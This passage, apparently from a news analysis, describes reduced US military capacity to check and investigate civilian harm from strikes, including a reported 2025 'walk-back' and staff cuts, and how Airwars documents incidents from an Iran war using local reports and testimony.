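US capacity for this work seems to have shrunk. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to place civilian-harm specialists at its commands and handle reports of harm more consistently. A May 2026 analysis from Airwars' Civilian Protection Monitor describes a US "walk-back" in 2025 on commitments to protect civilians, in the same year that the Netherlands made major improvements. Staff cuts like those Bloomberg linked to the missing civilian-harm check at Minab can also weaken investigations after a strike, because the people who do the checks and the investigations are often the same or work closely together.

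Outside groups fill part of the gap. By June 2026 Airwars had tracked 1,000 incidents of harm caused by all sides in the 40-day Iran war, across 14 countries. It works mostly from local reports, photographs and testimony. These can establish that a family died in a house, but only the military's own files could reveal why the house was on a target list.
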